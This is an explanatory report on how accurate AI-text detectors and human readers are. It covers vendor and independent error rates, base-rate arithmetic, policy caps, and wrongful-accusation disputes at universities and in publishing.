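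Finally, the researchers ran every AI passage through StealthGPT, a humanizer, on its default settings. Pangram still missed at most 5% of the passages in any genre, while OriginalityAI missed 2% to 21% and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%. The rewriting often damaged the text. For example, StealthGPT added a "recent court loss" to Claude's news story about a failed bill in North Dakota. The test covered only one humanizer, which nobody had tuned to evade Pangram specifically.

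The test may have been easier than real use. About half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, and some contained no full stops, which should make them easy to distinguish from a chatbot's writing. One of the paper's examples of short AI text is Claude Sonnet 4 declining to write a joke about people with dwarfism. The human passages were also public, so a detector's developer might have trained on some of them. Still, detectors differed widely on the same texts, and these factors don't explain that as easily.

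The study also provides a check on vendors' claims about each other. Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) reported a false-positive rate of 9.24% for OriginalityAI and a miss rate of 10.02% for GPTZero. Both did far better on those measures in Jabarian and Imas's test the following year. The products had probably improved by then, but Pangram also chose the texts on which it tested its rivals, which may explain part of the difference.

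### Pangram 4 and the tests of 2026

Pangram released its fourth-generation detector on 29 July 2026. The abstract of the company's own report (by Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 4 Technical Report*) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041% and a false-negative rate of 0.34%. These are the vendor's figures, and Utomo gives the counts behind them:

| Texts in Pangram's tests | Number | Errors | Error rate |
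|---|---|---|---|
| Human, English | 1,000,000 | 41 wrongly flagged | 0.0041% |
| Human, 104 languages | 996,273 | 14 wrongly flagged | 0.0014% |
| AI, English, 26 models | 519,993 | 1,766 missed | 0.34% |

The abstract also gives an AUROC of 0.9916, which is too low to come from the same scores on the same texts as the catch rate and false-positive rate. A detector that catches 99.66% of AI text at a false-positive rate of 0.0041% must have an AUROC of at least 0.9965, because loosening the threshold never lowers the catch rate. The AUROC presumably comes from a harder set of texts, or from a score that doesn't match the final labels exactly.

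Outside tests are broadly consistent with the false-positive figure. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain almost no AI text, and it flagged two. That isn't surprising, since one would expect about 0.8 flags at the company's rate. An open detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or about 8%. Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1 on another 9,687 documents, none of which it flagged, so the combined total is two flags in about 29,800. That is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.02%, which is five times what the company reports but still very low.

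The other detectors vary a great deal, even among products that universities pay for. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) describes a Vrije Universiteit Brussel study of 160 academic papers, each at least 4,000 words long. Pangram, Turnitin and Copyleaks flagged none of the human papers as AI-written, but Turnitin, which is widely used in universities, missed every paper that AI had written in full. So people can reasonably reach opposite conclusions about whether AI detectors work, depending on which detector they used and when.

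### Writers whose first language isn't English

The most famous objection to detectors comes from a 2023 study, in which Liang and colleagues found that the detectors of the time wrongly flagged more than half of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Low perplexity may explain this result. People with smaller vocabularies tend to choose common words and safe constructions, which are easy for a language model to predict. A detector that treats predictability as a sign of AI will therefore tend to flag people who write simply.

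Later results are much better. The company's model card, *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), reports that this version flagged none of the same 91 essays. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the essays have been public for years and the card warns that developers can train on published benchmarks. Even without that problem, zero errors in 91 essays would be compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. In the Brussels study, Pangram also flagged none of the 40 papers by people writing in English as a second language, but zero errors in 40 papers would be compatible with a rate of 7.5%.

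Pangram says that version 3.3 reduced false positives on non-native writing, which implies that version 3.2 still had some. The model card also lists a 0.17% false-positive rate for academic writing that Google had translated into English, compared with 0.02% for English academic writing in general. But there were only 600 translated texts, so 0.17% is a single error. Comparing false-positive rates across language backgrounds requires thousands of essays of known origin, and public tests have used dozens.

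Current essays can't easily fill the gap. When the American Association for Cancer Research screened its submissions with Pangram, authors at institutions in non-English-speaking countries appeared more than twice as likely to use language models. They may have been, since they have more reason to want help with English. But the estimate comes from Pangram's own flags, so a bias against these authors would produce the same pattern.

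### Where accuracy falls

Pangram 4 doesn't accept texts under 50 words, so the company's error rates don't apply to most social media comments. Pangram 3.2 sometimes labelled AI documents of more than 2,000 words as "mixed" because it misclassified the later segments as human writing. The company says version 3.3 does this less often.

The false-positive rate also varies by genre. In the company's own tests of Pangram 3.3, it was between 0% and 0.04% for news, recipes, film scripts and most other kinds of human writing, but 0.49% for poetry. The company also warns in the card of more errors on bullet points, technical manuals, templated text and dense equations. Kharisma quotes a Hacker News user who said that a text passed as human once he removed three bullet symbols and changed no words. That is only one anecdote, but it fits the warning.

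In other languages, Pangram 4's main problem is missed AI text. By the company's figures, which Kharisma reproduces, it misses 0.28% of AI text in Czech, 0.34% in English, 0.89% in Spanish, 1.78% in French, 3.17% in Persian and 5.32% in Urdu. The overall rate for 18 languages is 1.24%. (Utomo lists 23,578 misses in 190,149 texts, which would be 12.4%. The overall rate can't be higher than the worst language's 5.32%, so the count probably has a misplaced digit.) False positives remain rare, at most 0.036%, in Ukrainian.

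Pangram 4 did much worse in an outside test. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, it caught only 71% of the non-English AI texts in a benchmark, although an open detector caught just 36%. The difference between this 29% miss rate and the company's 1% is too large to be chance. The benchmark's texts may be shorter than the company's or come from other models and languages, but anyone who checks non-English text in bulk should probably measure the miss rate on their own material before relying on the company's figure.

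Detectors have the most trouble with text that people and AI wrote together, partly because people disagree about how to label it. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) describes a detector that sorts texts into four classes, from human to fully AI. Its unstable verdicts were concentrated in the two middle classes, "low AI" and "high AI", and training on deliberately altered examples helped most with those two. Pangram has conceded that the boundaries between its own categories are "more of an art than a science", according to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*. In the version the article describes, free users saw lightly assisted text labeled "human", while paying users saw the finer category.

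The error rate can therefore depend more on how a checker treats the middle categories than on which detector they use. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, counting "mixed" as AI and accepting low-confidence verdicts raised GPTZero's false-positive rate on pre-ChatGPT essays roughly tenfold. Pangram 4 seems to have improved on human writing polished with Grammarly or a similar tool. The company says the new version labels 0.01% of such texts as fully AI, down from 0.18% for the previous generation.

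### New models and changing human style

A classifier learns from the output of models that existed when its developers trained it. In a study of scientific abstracts, Ren and colleagues trained small classifiers on the output of one model at a time and tested them on single sentences. The classifiers almost always caught more than 89% of the sentences from the model they were trained on, but one trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the sentences by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

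Pangram had the same problem on a larger scale. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram labelled only 34% of the model's abstracts as AI-generated or AI-assisted, although it was near-perfect on older models. At about that time, Pangram reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. The researchers weren't certain why the results differed, but suggest that their prompt and the length of the texts may have contributed. When the company later announced Pangram 3.3, it acknowledged that some text from new OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human. Detection improved a great deal after the May update.

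For about two months, then, the best commercial detector may have missed most of one popular model's output, at least for this kind of text. Pangram reports no meaningful correlation between a model's release date and how often Pangram 4 misses it, which suggests that newer models are generally no harder to detect. But the company calculated this after training the detector, so it is weak evidence about the weeks before an update, when the GPT-5.4 misses occurred.

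Ren and colleagues suggest a remedy that suits large platforms, which have many more texts to learn from than a teacher with thirty essays. The checker regularly retrains its classifier on a batch of newly submitted, unlabelled texts alongside texts of known origin, rather than judging each text separately with a fixed classifier. If thousands of people use the same new model, their texts will resemble each other and differ from the known human ones, so the classifier can learn to separate them before anyone has labelled an example. In the experiments, this worked about as well as training on labelled output from the new model.

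Human writing changes too, and it is harder to keep detectors up to date with those changes, because developers can always generate more AI text but can't easily verify that a person wrote something in 2026. To measure the effect, the researchers pretended that chatbots had become common in 2010, trained a classifier on abstracts from that year, and tested it on later ones. The share of human sentences it wrongly flagged as AI, an error that can lead to false accusations, rose from 14% for 2010 to 27% for 2020. These were small classifiers judging single sentences, and Pangram 3.3.2 seemed to handle recent abstracts much better.

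### Critics who changed their minds

In his April 2026 post *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, the science writer Tim Requarth argued that Pangram was decent for studying trends across many texts but not for judging individuals. After an argument with the company's chief executive, he went back to the technical literature and called independent computer scientists. He then added a correction saying that he had got this "partly wrong" and that Pangram is "quite accurate" on fully AI-generated text from major models, even when the text is short.

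He still thinks company-reported error rates deserve scepticism outside the laboratory, and the GPT-5.4 and non-English results support him. His original post also describes an experiment by James Taranto of the *Wall Street Journal*, who ran three of the paper's opinion articles through Pangram's website after researchers using the same detector had reported AI text in them. The researchers' database listed one article as "mixed", but the website rated it 100% human. The database listed another as "AI", but the website rated it 44% AI. The researchers may have used a different version or divided the articles differently, but an accused writer would still have good reason to object.

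Requarth's other remaining objection is to how people use the results. He criticises Pangram's chief executive for publicly naming journalists whose work the detector had flagged, even though the company's 2024 report discouraged using the detector as the "sole arbiter" in cases of academic misconduct. Better accuracy weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because readers see the verdict but not the detector's error rate for that kind of article.

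He has since raised a broader problem, which thehuman2ai's *Slate* (2026) summarises. Detectors examine the final prose, but AI may influence journalism more through the research, the framing and the choice of story. Desai and colleagues offer some evidence from stories that people wrote in their own words using a model's ideas. Pangram 4.1 correctly labelled the prose of 96% of these stories as human. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of them, but Gemini 4 Argon, which judges prose about as well, did so in only 30%.

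## What do small error rates amount to when millions of texts are checked?

A false-positive rate of 1% doesn't mean that 1% of the flagged texts are human-written, because it is a share of the human texts and not of the flags. Let *f* be the false-positive rate, *d* the share of AI texts that the detector catches and *b* the base rate, or AI's share of all the texts. The detector then correctly flags a share *bd* of all the texts and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*)*f*, so:

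Share of flags that are wrong = (1 − *b*)*f* / [(1 − *b*)*f* + *bd*]

For one million texts and a detector that catches 99% of AI text, this gives:

| False-positive rate | AI share of texts | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.0041% | 10% | 99,000 | 37 | 0.04% |
| 0.0041% | 1% | 9,900 | 41 | 0.4% |

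The lower rate is Pangram's own reported figure for Pangram 4. If the rate were 0.02%, the highest compatible with the outside tests, the third row would have 180 wrongly flagged texts instead of 37.

The Week's *Pangram* (2026), an article about a prize-winning short story that the detector had flagged, expresses the company's figure as one error in 24,000 cases. The chance that a flagged author is innocent is higher and depends on the share of checked texts that AI wrote. It is about 1 in 2,700 if AI wrote 10% of the texts, 1 in 245 if it wrote 1%, and 1 in 25 if it wrote 0.1%. Nobody knows which of these percentages is closest for prize-winning stories.

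### Who gets the false positives

An average error rate is also a poor guide to a particular writer's risk of being wrongly flagged. Pangram's previous version wrongly flagged 0.49% of human poems in the company's own tests, so a poetry magazine with 10,000 human submissions should have expected about 49 false flags. At Pangram 4's average rate, the magazine would expect none or one.

Some detectors may flag published writing as AI-generated, as they do the US Constitution, because models were trained on it. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes how the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from a book she published in 2019. One detector rated one of them as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. Jonathan Bailey, a plagiarism expert, told The College Fix that students with learning differences are "especially vulnerable to false results".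 That is plausible, but he gave no error rate for these students.

Clustering matters most when a detector checks the same person many times. Requarth relays a calculation by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. If a detector wrongly flags one human text in 10,000 and each student submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of written work over four years, 5% to 10% of students will be falsely accused at some point. At Pangram 4's reported rate, the share would be 2% to 4%. The number of submissions seems high, at roughly four to eight a week in term time, but even 100 essays per student would give 1% at Narayanan's error rate.

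This calculation treats every check as independent of the others. If one student in 5,000 writes in a way that makes the detector flag half of their essays, and it never wrongly flags anybody else, the average false-flag rate is still 1 in 10,000. The detector then wrongly flags far fewer students, but it flags each of them dozens of times.

A second flag is weaker evidence when errors cluster, though a disciplinary board would probably find it very convincing. The chance of two false flags on a student's first two essays would be 1 in 100 million if the errors were independent, but it is 1 in 20,000 in the clustered example. Running the same essay through the same detector again provides even less evidence, because whatever caused a false flag the first time is still there.

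### How certain a checker needs to be

How many errors are acceptable depends on what happens to the people behind the flagged texts. Let *p* be the probability that AI wrote a text, given its score and the base rate. If the checker flags the text, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false accusation. If the checker lets it through, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. Flagging makes sense only when the second cost is larger, which means when:

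*p* > cost of false accusation / (cost of false accusation + cost of miss)

If a false accusation and a miss are equally bad, the checker should flag any text that is more likely than not to be AI-generated. If a false accusation is five times as bad as a miss, the checker should flag a text only when the probability that it is AI-generated is above 83%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the probability must be above 99.9%. The threshold should be set at the score that corresponds to the required probability.

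A ratio of five might be reasonable for a shopping site that filters out AI-generated product reviews, since hiding a genuine review does the reviewer little harm. If AI wrote 10% of the reviews, the detector with a 1% false-positive rate is good enough, because about 92% of its flags are correct.

At a ratio of 1,000, the same detector would be indefensible for disciplining students. Pangram 4 would meet that standard at its reported error rate if AI wrote 10% of the essays, because 99.96% of its flags would be correct. It would not meet it if the true false-positive rate were 0.02%, or if AI wrote only 1% of the essays. These ratios are illustrations, but a university that punishes students based on a detector's score is implicitly choosing a ratio.

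### Estimating a total without judging anyone

A researcher who wants to know how much of a scientific literature AI wrote doesn't have to decide about any single paper. If the detector flags a share *F* of all papers, the researcher can work backwards:

AI share = (*F* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In the first row of the table, the detector flags 10.8% of the texts, and (10.8 − 1) / (99 − 1) gives the true share of 10%. This calculation corrects for the 9,000 false positives but doesn't identify them. It would work even for OpenAI's 2023 classifier if its 26% catch rate and 9% false-positive rate held exactly. The classifier would flag 10.7% of the texts, and (10.7 − 9) / (26 − 9) is again 10%.

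The estimate is accurate only if the rates are right for the texts being checked. If that classifier's false-positive rate were 10% on this literature, the same calculation would give an AI share of 15%. A larger gap between *d* and *f* makes the estimate less sensitive to such errors, so the best threshold here is roughly the one that maximises the gap. That threshold may be much too low for disciplinary cases. Researchers can measure *f* on papers from before ChatGPT, but *d* is harder to measure because they don't know how today's authors prompt and edit.

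The same results can be used to estimate overall trends and to judge individual articles. Requarth discusses a University of Maryland preprint whose co-authors include four Pangram employees. The researchers ran Pangram's detector on 250,000 newspaper articles and reported AI-generated text in 9% of US news. The lead author, Jenna Russell, said that the team reports aggregate trends and doesn't accuse anyone, but the researchers also put the labels for individual articles in a searchable public database. If Pangram wrongly flagged one human article in 10,000, about 23 of those labels would be false accusations. These errors would change the 9% estimate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, but they could matter a great deal to the journalists who wrote the articles.

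### Policy caps

Few institutions can quantify the harm of a false accusation, so Jabarian and Imas propose that they instead set a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate they are willing to accept. The institution then adjusts each detector's threshold to keep its false-positive rate within the cap on a relevant sample of human-written texts, and picks the detector that misses the least AI text.

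The main advantage of capping the false-positive rate is that it makes detectors comparable, because a score of 0.5 means something different in each product but a false-positive rate of 0.5% means the same thing in all of them. Of the four detectors Jabarian and Imas tested, only Pangram still caught nearly all AI text at a 0.5% cap. Even at a cap of 0.01%, it missed only about 1% of passages for most models. GPTZero and OriginalityAI did badly at the strictest cap and much better at 1%, while the open-source RoBERTa classifier missed most AI text at every cap. Jabarian and Imas recommend a conservative cap for education, partly because it would avoid flagging most students who use only a grammar checker.

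The strictest results are uncertain because they rest on only 1,992 human passages. A single false positive among them is a rate of 0.05%, so a threshold meets a 0.01% cap only if it flags none of them. Even then, by the rule of thumb for zero errors, the true rate could be as high as 0.15%. To confirm that a detector meets a 0.01% cap, an institution would need to test about 30,000 texts known to be written by humans and find no false positives. A university might have that many essays from before 2022, but a small magazine wouldn't.

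A cap on the false positive rate also doesn't fix the share of flags that are wrong, which depends on how many of the texts AI wrote. With a cap of 0.5% and a detector that catches 99% of AI text, about 4% of flags are wrong if AI wrote a tenth of the texts, and a third are wrong if it wrote a hundredth. Because the cap limits an average, a detector can also meet it while repeatedly and wrongly flagging the same few people. An institution could guard against that by applying the cap separately to groups such as non-native speakers, if it had enough essays from each.

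### Disputes at universities

The most thoroughly documented case is *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), decided by a trial court in New York State. In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, submitted an essay for a course on world civilization. His professor gave it a zero and reported him, citing a Turnitin score of 100% AI. Newby denied using AI to write it. A tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with it, and his parents had run it through two other detectors, which both gave a 0% chance of AI. Adelphi ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal. In court papers quoted by Newsday, the university called Turnitin "reliable" and said that the professor had also relied on the essay's content and ten years of experience.

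Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding in January 2026 and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She held that the professor had undermined the accusation by emailing Newby, after reporting him, to encourage him to contest the decision. She also found that Adelphi had ignored the other two detectors, had given Newby no chance to consult an adviser of his choice, and had let the same official decide both the case and the appeal. She made no finding about whether Turnitin's score was correct, so the case is a good argument for fair procedures but little evidence about detectors.

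Other cases also leave authorship unresolved. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student won an appeal after receiving an F for allegedly AI-generated work. The University of Michigan put a student on probation and told her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She is suing, and alleges that instructors could mistake writing traits related to her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders for signs of AI. In July, the court ruled only that she couldn't sue anonymously, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026).

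Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI. Her accusers had pointed to allegedly invented references and other signs of AI in her book, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). Anyone can check for an invented reference by looking for the source, which makes it a different kind of evidence from a detector's score.

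Many universities have decided against using detectors in misconduct cases. Requarth writes that New York University, where he teaches, has disabled Turnitin's AI detection, and that the University of Texas at Austin has prohibited third-party detectors for evaluating student work. Turnitin warns in its documentation against using the detector's result as the sole basis for action against a student.

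### Disputes in publishing

Authors usually have no way to appeal. In 2026, Hachette cancelled the US release of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and withdrew the British edition. A detection program had rated the novel 78% AI-generated, according to Dunne's *Major publisher Hachette pulls horror novel 'Shy Girl' over AI allegations*. Ballard maintained that her own writing was original, and Publishers Weekly (2026) quotes a critic saying Hachette had cancelled her "without a chance to defend herself".

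In November 2026 an agent withdrew Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's debut novel, *Wild Horse Country*, after a British publisher ran it through Pangram. The agent acknowledged that the author had shown her eleven drafts and a notebook of plans. O'Connor Mertens denies using AI and says her drafts, handwritten notes and research prove it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026). The publishing commentator Kathleen Schmidt asked why Pangram had flagged the book if two other detectors hadn't.

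The other two detectors may have been worse at catching AI text. In Jabarian and Imas's test, OriginalityAI missed 19% of AI passages at its 0.5 threshold. A clean result from a detector like that lowers the odds of AI authorship about fivefold, while a flag from one that catches 97% of AI texts and wrongly flags 0.03% of human ones raises the odds about 3,000-fold. So one flag can outweigh two clean results, at least for texts like those in the tests. This doesn't establish that Pangram was right about the novel, because the tests compared human texts with AI ones, and a book that has been through eleven drafts may not fit either category.

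Drafts don't settle whether a writer used AI either. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, points out that a writer can give all their notes and drafts to a model and have it fix the plot or finish the manuscript. She also describes how early drafts seem to have hurt Thélyson Orélien, whose novel was longlisted for the Prix Goncourt. His Canadian publisher dropped him after finding evidence of AI use in those drafts.

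Some disputes stay unresolved. The detector Pangram flagged nearly all of "The Blue Fighter", the story for which Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing, as AI-generated. He told reporters that it was entirely his own work, and The Week left open whether to trust him or the detector.

### The cost of not checking

Not using detectors also harms people, though those people are harder to identify. *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when so many AI-generated stories arrived that it temporarily stopped accepting submissions. People who had written their own stories couldn't submit them either. Honest students also lose out if a teacher grades on a curve and some classmates hand in essays written by a chatbot.

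By the earlier arithmetic, if 10% of texts are AI-generated and Pangram 4's reported error rate is right, a university that refuses to check misses about 2,700 AI texts for every false flag it avoids. If the true false-positive rate is 0.02%, it misses 550. A university could still reasonably refuse if it thinks one wrongful punishment is worse than hundreds of undetected essays, but it should recognise that it is making this trade-off.

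Checking also affects writers whom nobody has accused, which false-positive rates don't measure. The journalist Alex Kirshner, quoted by The Week, runs his work through Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences to pass its check. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, told NPR that she has given up em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas, after a prospective client's detectors flagged a sample she says she wrote herself. The client hired someone else but said the decision was based on experience and fit.

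Institutions can also reduce the harm of a false positive by responding less severely to a flag. Friedman suggests that an editor who sees one could ask the author how they used AI. Neil Clarke, who edits *Clarkesworld*, doesn't use detectors to screen submissions himself, but thinks they could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He told NPR that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". A writer whose story one magazine wrongly rejects can send it to another. But if every magazine uses the same detector, it will probably make the same mistake about that story each time.

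## Can human readers do better, and what would it cost to rely on them?

A few people recognise AI writing about as well as the best detectors, but most do little better than chance. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found both kinds of reader among nine freelancers they hired online.

The researchers took 150 nonfiction articles, averaging a little over 700 words, from eight American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A language model then wrote an article of similar length from each title and subtitle. Readers saw the articles in batches of 60, half human and half AI, in random order and without titles. They labelled each article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that influenced their decision and wrote a paragraph explaining it. They received no feedback on whether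 their labels were correct.

### Who could tell

Five people read the first batch of articles, some written by humans and some by GPT-4o. Four of them either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing. One of these four used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama every day, but worked in finance and operations. On average, the four flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-generated, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The fifth reader, who edited AI-generated text daily, got nearly everything right.

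To find more people like the fifth, the researchers recruited ten candidates who had a background in writing or editing and often used language models. They tested them on five articles that most of the first group had got wrong. Five candidates passed, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the whole first batch. Six of the ten therefore didn't qualify, so frequent use isn't enough on its own, although the paper's title suggests it is.

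The four who did, together with the original good reader, judged all 300 articles. The table gives the result of their majority vote, along with the worst individual results in each batch:

| AI articles written by | Caught by the majority | Caught by the weakest reader | Highest false-positive rate of any reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80% | 30% |
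| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 17% | 10% |
| o1-pro, humanized | 100% | 0% | 23% |

The readers' majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles, labeling an o1-pro article as human writing. The researchers had chosen the readers partly for their scores on the first batch, so the other four batches are the fairer test, and they include the one error. The main limitation is the sample size, since zero false positives in 120 human articles is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 2.5%.

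The vote helped a great deal. Individually, the five readers caught 87% of the AI articles on average and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would miss about 2% of the AI articles and wrongly flag about 0.2% of the human ones. The errors probably were fairly independent, because the readers looked for different things. One noticed that AI articles kept quoting people called Emily or Sarah, names that appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Another checked whether the quotations sounded like real speech, and a third looked at how the article flowed.

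Vocabulary was the most common cue, appearing in 53% of their explanations, followed by sentence structure (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%), originality (24%) and quotations (22%). The inexperienced readers misread some of these cues. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, and they expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the opposite is true.

Paraphrasing made little difference. When GPT-4o rewrote its own articles sentence by sentence, the experts mentioned "AI vocabulary" in their explanations even more often. For the humanized batch, Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 for a list of clues to AI writing, compiled the lists into a guide, and told o1-pro to write articles that avoided everything in it. One expert decided that contractions and slang were signs of a human writer and labelled every AI article in this batch human. The other four still caught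 between 87% and 100% of them, though with less confidence.

### Most readers can't

Studies mostly find that ordinary readers do little better than guessing when they try to identify AI-generated text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicions in Amazon book reviews, summarises several of these studies. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, people judged AI-written self-presentations correctly 50–52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. Readers of poetry were right 46.6% of the time, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

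More recent studies have found similar results. Nearly 2,000 people in a Villanova University study couldn't tell AI short stories from human ones, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), 214 people judged 500 texts in ten genres and were right about 59% of the time, compared with 88% for two automated tools.

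Expertise in the subject doesn't seem to help much either. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, gave eight urologists the published abstracts of 15 urology studies, plus versions that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had written from the same papers. The urologists recognised 49% of the AI abstracts, but only 40% of Claude's, and wrongly called 38% of the human ones AI. They agreed with each other no more than expected by chance, so taking a vote wouldn't make them reliable. If they voted independently, a majority of five such readers would catch about 49% of AI abstracts and wrongly flag about 28% of human ones.

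This is the best test with 2026 models, but it doesn't replicate the expert result, because the researchers recruited people who know urology rather than people who edit AI text for a living. Abstracts are also short and follow a rigid format.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which teachers tried to distinguish English learners' essays from AI-generated ones. New teachers couldn't tell them apart. Experienced teachers did slightly better on good essays but failed on weak ones, perhaps because they didn't expect a model to write badly on request. Both groups were overconfident.

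Some studies do find that people can detect AI text accurately. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) report an average accuracy of 87.6% for 19 annotators across nine languages, although a preprint was out in early 2025, so the AI text came from older models. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers distinguished specialists' answers from chatbots' with 83% accuracy. A doctor's quick reply is probably easier to tell from a chatbot's writing than a polished abstract is. Accuracy depends on the reader and the text, and a reader's confidence is usually a poor guide to it.

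Feedback can help readers detect AI-generated text. Milička and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and told half the participants after each pair whether they had told them apart correctly. Those participants became more accurate and better at judging their own accuracy. Participants without feedback made most of their errors when they felt most certain.

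### What a panel costs

If five expert readers each spend four minutes judging a text and earn $30 an hour, their labor costs $10 per text. Judging a million texts would cost $10 million and take about 333,000 hours of reading.

The real study was more expensive. Russell and colleagues paid $2.82 per reading with bonuses, so five readings cost $14.10. The readers managed 8 to 12 articles an hour, partly because they had to write explanations. At ten an hour, a million texts would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people. Here is how that compares with the cost of automated checks and of writing the texts in the first place:

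| | Per text | Per million texts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing it, in the 2025 study | about $0.04 | $41,000 |
| Scan with GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.027 | $27,000 |
| Scan with Pangram 4.1 | $0.376 | $376,000 |
| Five readers, four minutes each at $30 an hour | $10 | $10 million |
| Five readers at the study's rates | $14.10 | $14.1 million |

The scan prices come from Desai and colleagues and are for documents averaging about 750 words. The writing cost is the $6.17 that Russell and colleagues estimate for generating their AI articles, divided by 150. A panel therefore costs about 340 times as much as the article it judges. Checking can cost more than writing even without human readers, since the Pangram scan costs about nine times as much as the article.

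A company could save some money by stopping as soon as three readers agree, since the other two can't change the result. If each reader is right 90% of the time, this takes 3.3 readings on average and lowers the price to about $9, which doesn't change the comparison much.

### Problems with selling the skill

Relying on human readers takes time as well as money. The readers in the study had a week for each batch of 60 texts, which is fine for a disputed novel but too long for a forum post. An author of the paper also spent about 20 hours communicating with them.

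It would be hard to hire enough qualified readers. If only four in ten experienced candidates qualify, a company that needs 250 full-time readers has to test more than 600 people who already have the right background. It might need more readers if they tire. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found in *Can Humans Tell?* that participants judging news items improved over the first 15 to 20 and got worse after about 30, increasingly calling everything fake. If each reader were limited to 30 texts a day, the company would need about 670 readers instead of 250, though that limit is a rough guess at best.

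The paper reports a median of 12 items per participant, which conflicts with its total of 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, or about two each.

The skill also goes out of date. The expert who fell to 80% on Claude's articles had never used Claude and relied heavily on a mental list of ChatGPT's favourite words. The expert who did well on GPT-4o caught 17% of o1-pro's articles. Models have changed a lot since then, and *StoryScope* (2026) calls AI style "increasingly fleeting", noting that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes than its predecessors. *StoryScope* could still separate AI stories from human ones by their narrative choices, even after the stories were edited for style, so readers who attend to plot may keep their skill longer than readers who look for em dashes. A company would still have to keep testing its readers on the output of new models.

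Customers would also want to know what to do when readers disagree. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters independently looked for AI-written answers among survey responses. They agreed on many but not all of the answers. Between them, they passed 11 participants whom automatic checks had flagged and suspected 6 whom the checks had not flagged. The study attributes their overall success mostly to respondents not trying to hide anything.

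Finally, a panel is hard to audit. Confirming a false-positive rate below 0.01% requires 30,000 human-written texts, and paying five readers to judge them would cost $423,000. The company would have to repeat the test whenever the readers changed.

Russell and colleagues see explanations as the main advantage of human readers, since an accused student can at least argue with a stated reason. But a clear explanation can still be wrong. When the experts wrongly flagged a human-written article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

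Software can now give reasons for its verdicts too. In 2025, Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the experts' guide and asked it to explain its answers. It caught 78% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 11% of the human ones. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude whether AI had written a story that went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The prize's organisers cleared the author. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was "just a few months early", because the latest models match Pangram's accuracy and mostly cite the same evidence as each other.

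### Cheap writing and costly reading

By the time *Clarkesworld* temporarily closed to submissions on 20 February 2023, it had received about 700 genuine stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, according to its editor, Neil Clarke. The people sending AI stories needed only a chatbot and a few minutes, but having a five-person panel read all 1,200 submissions would have cost about $17,000 at the study's rates. The actual cost would have been higher, because short stories are usually longer than 700 words.

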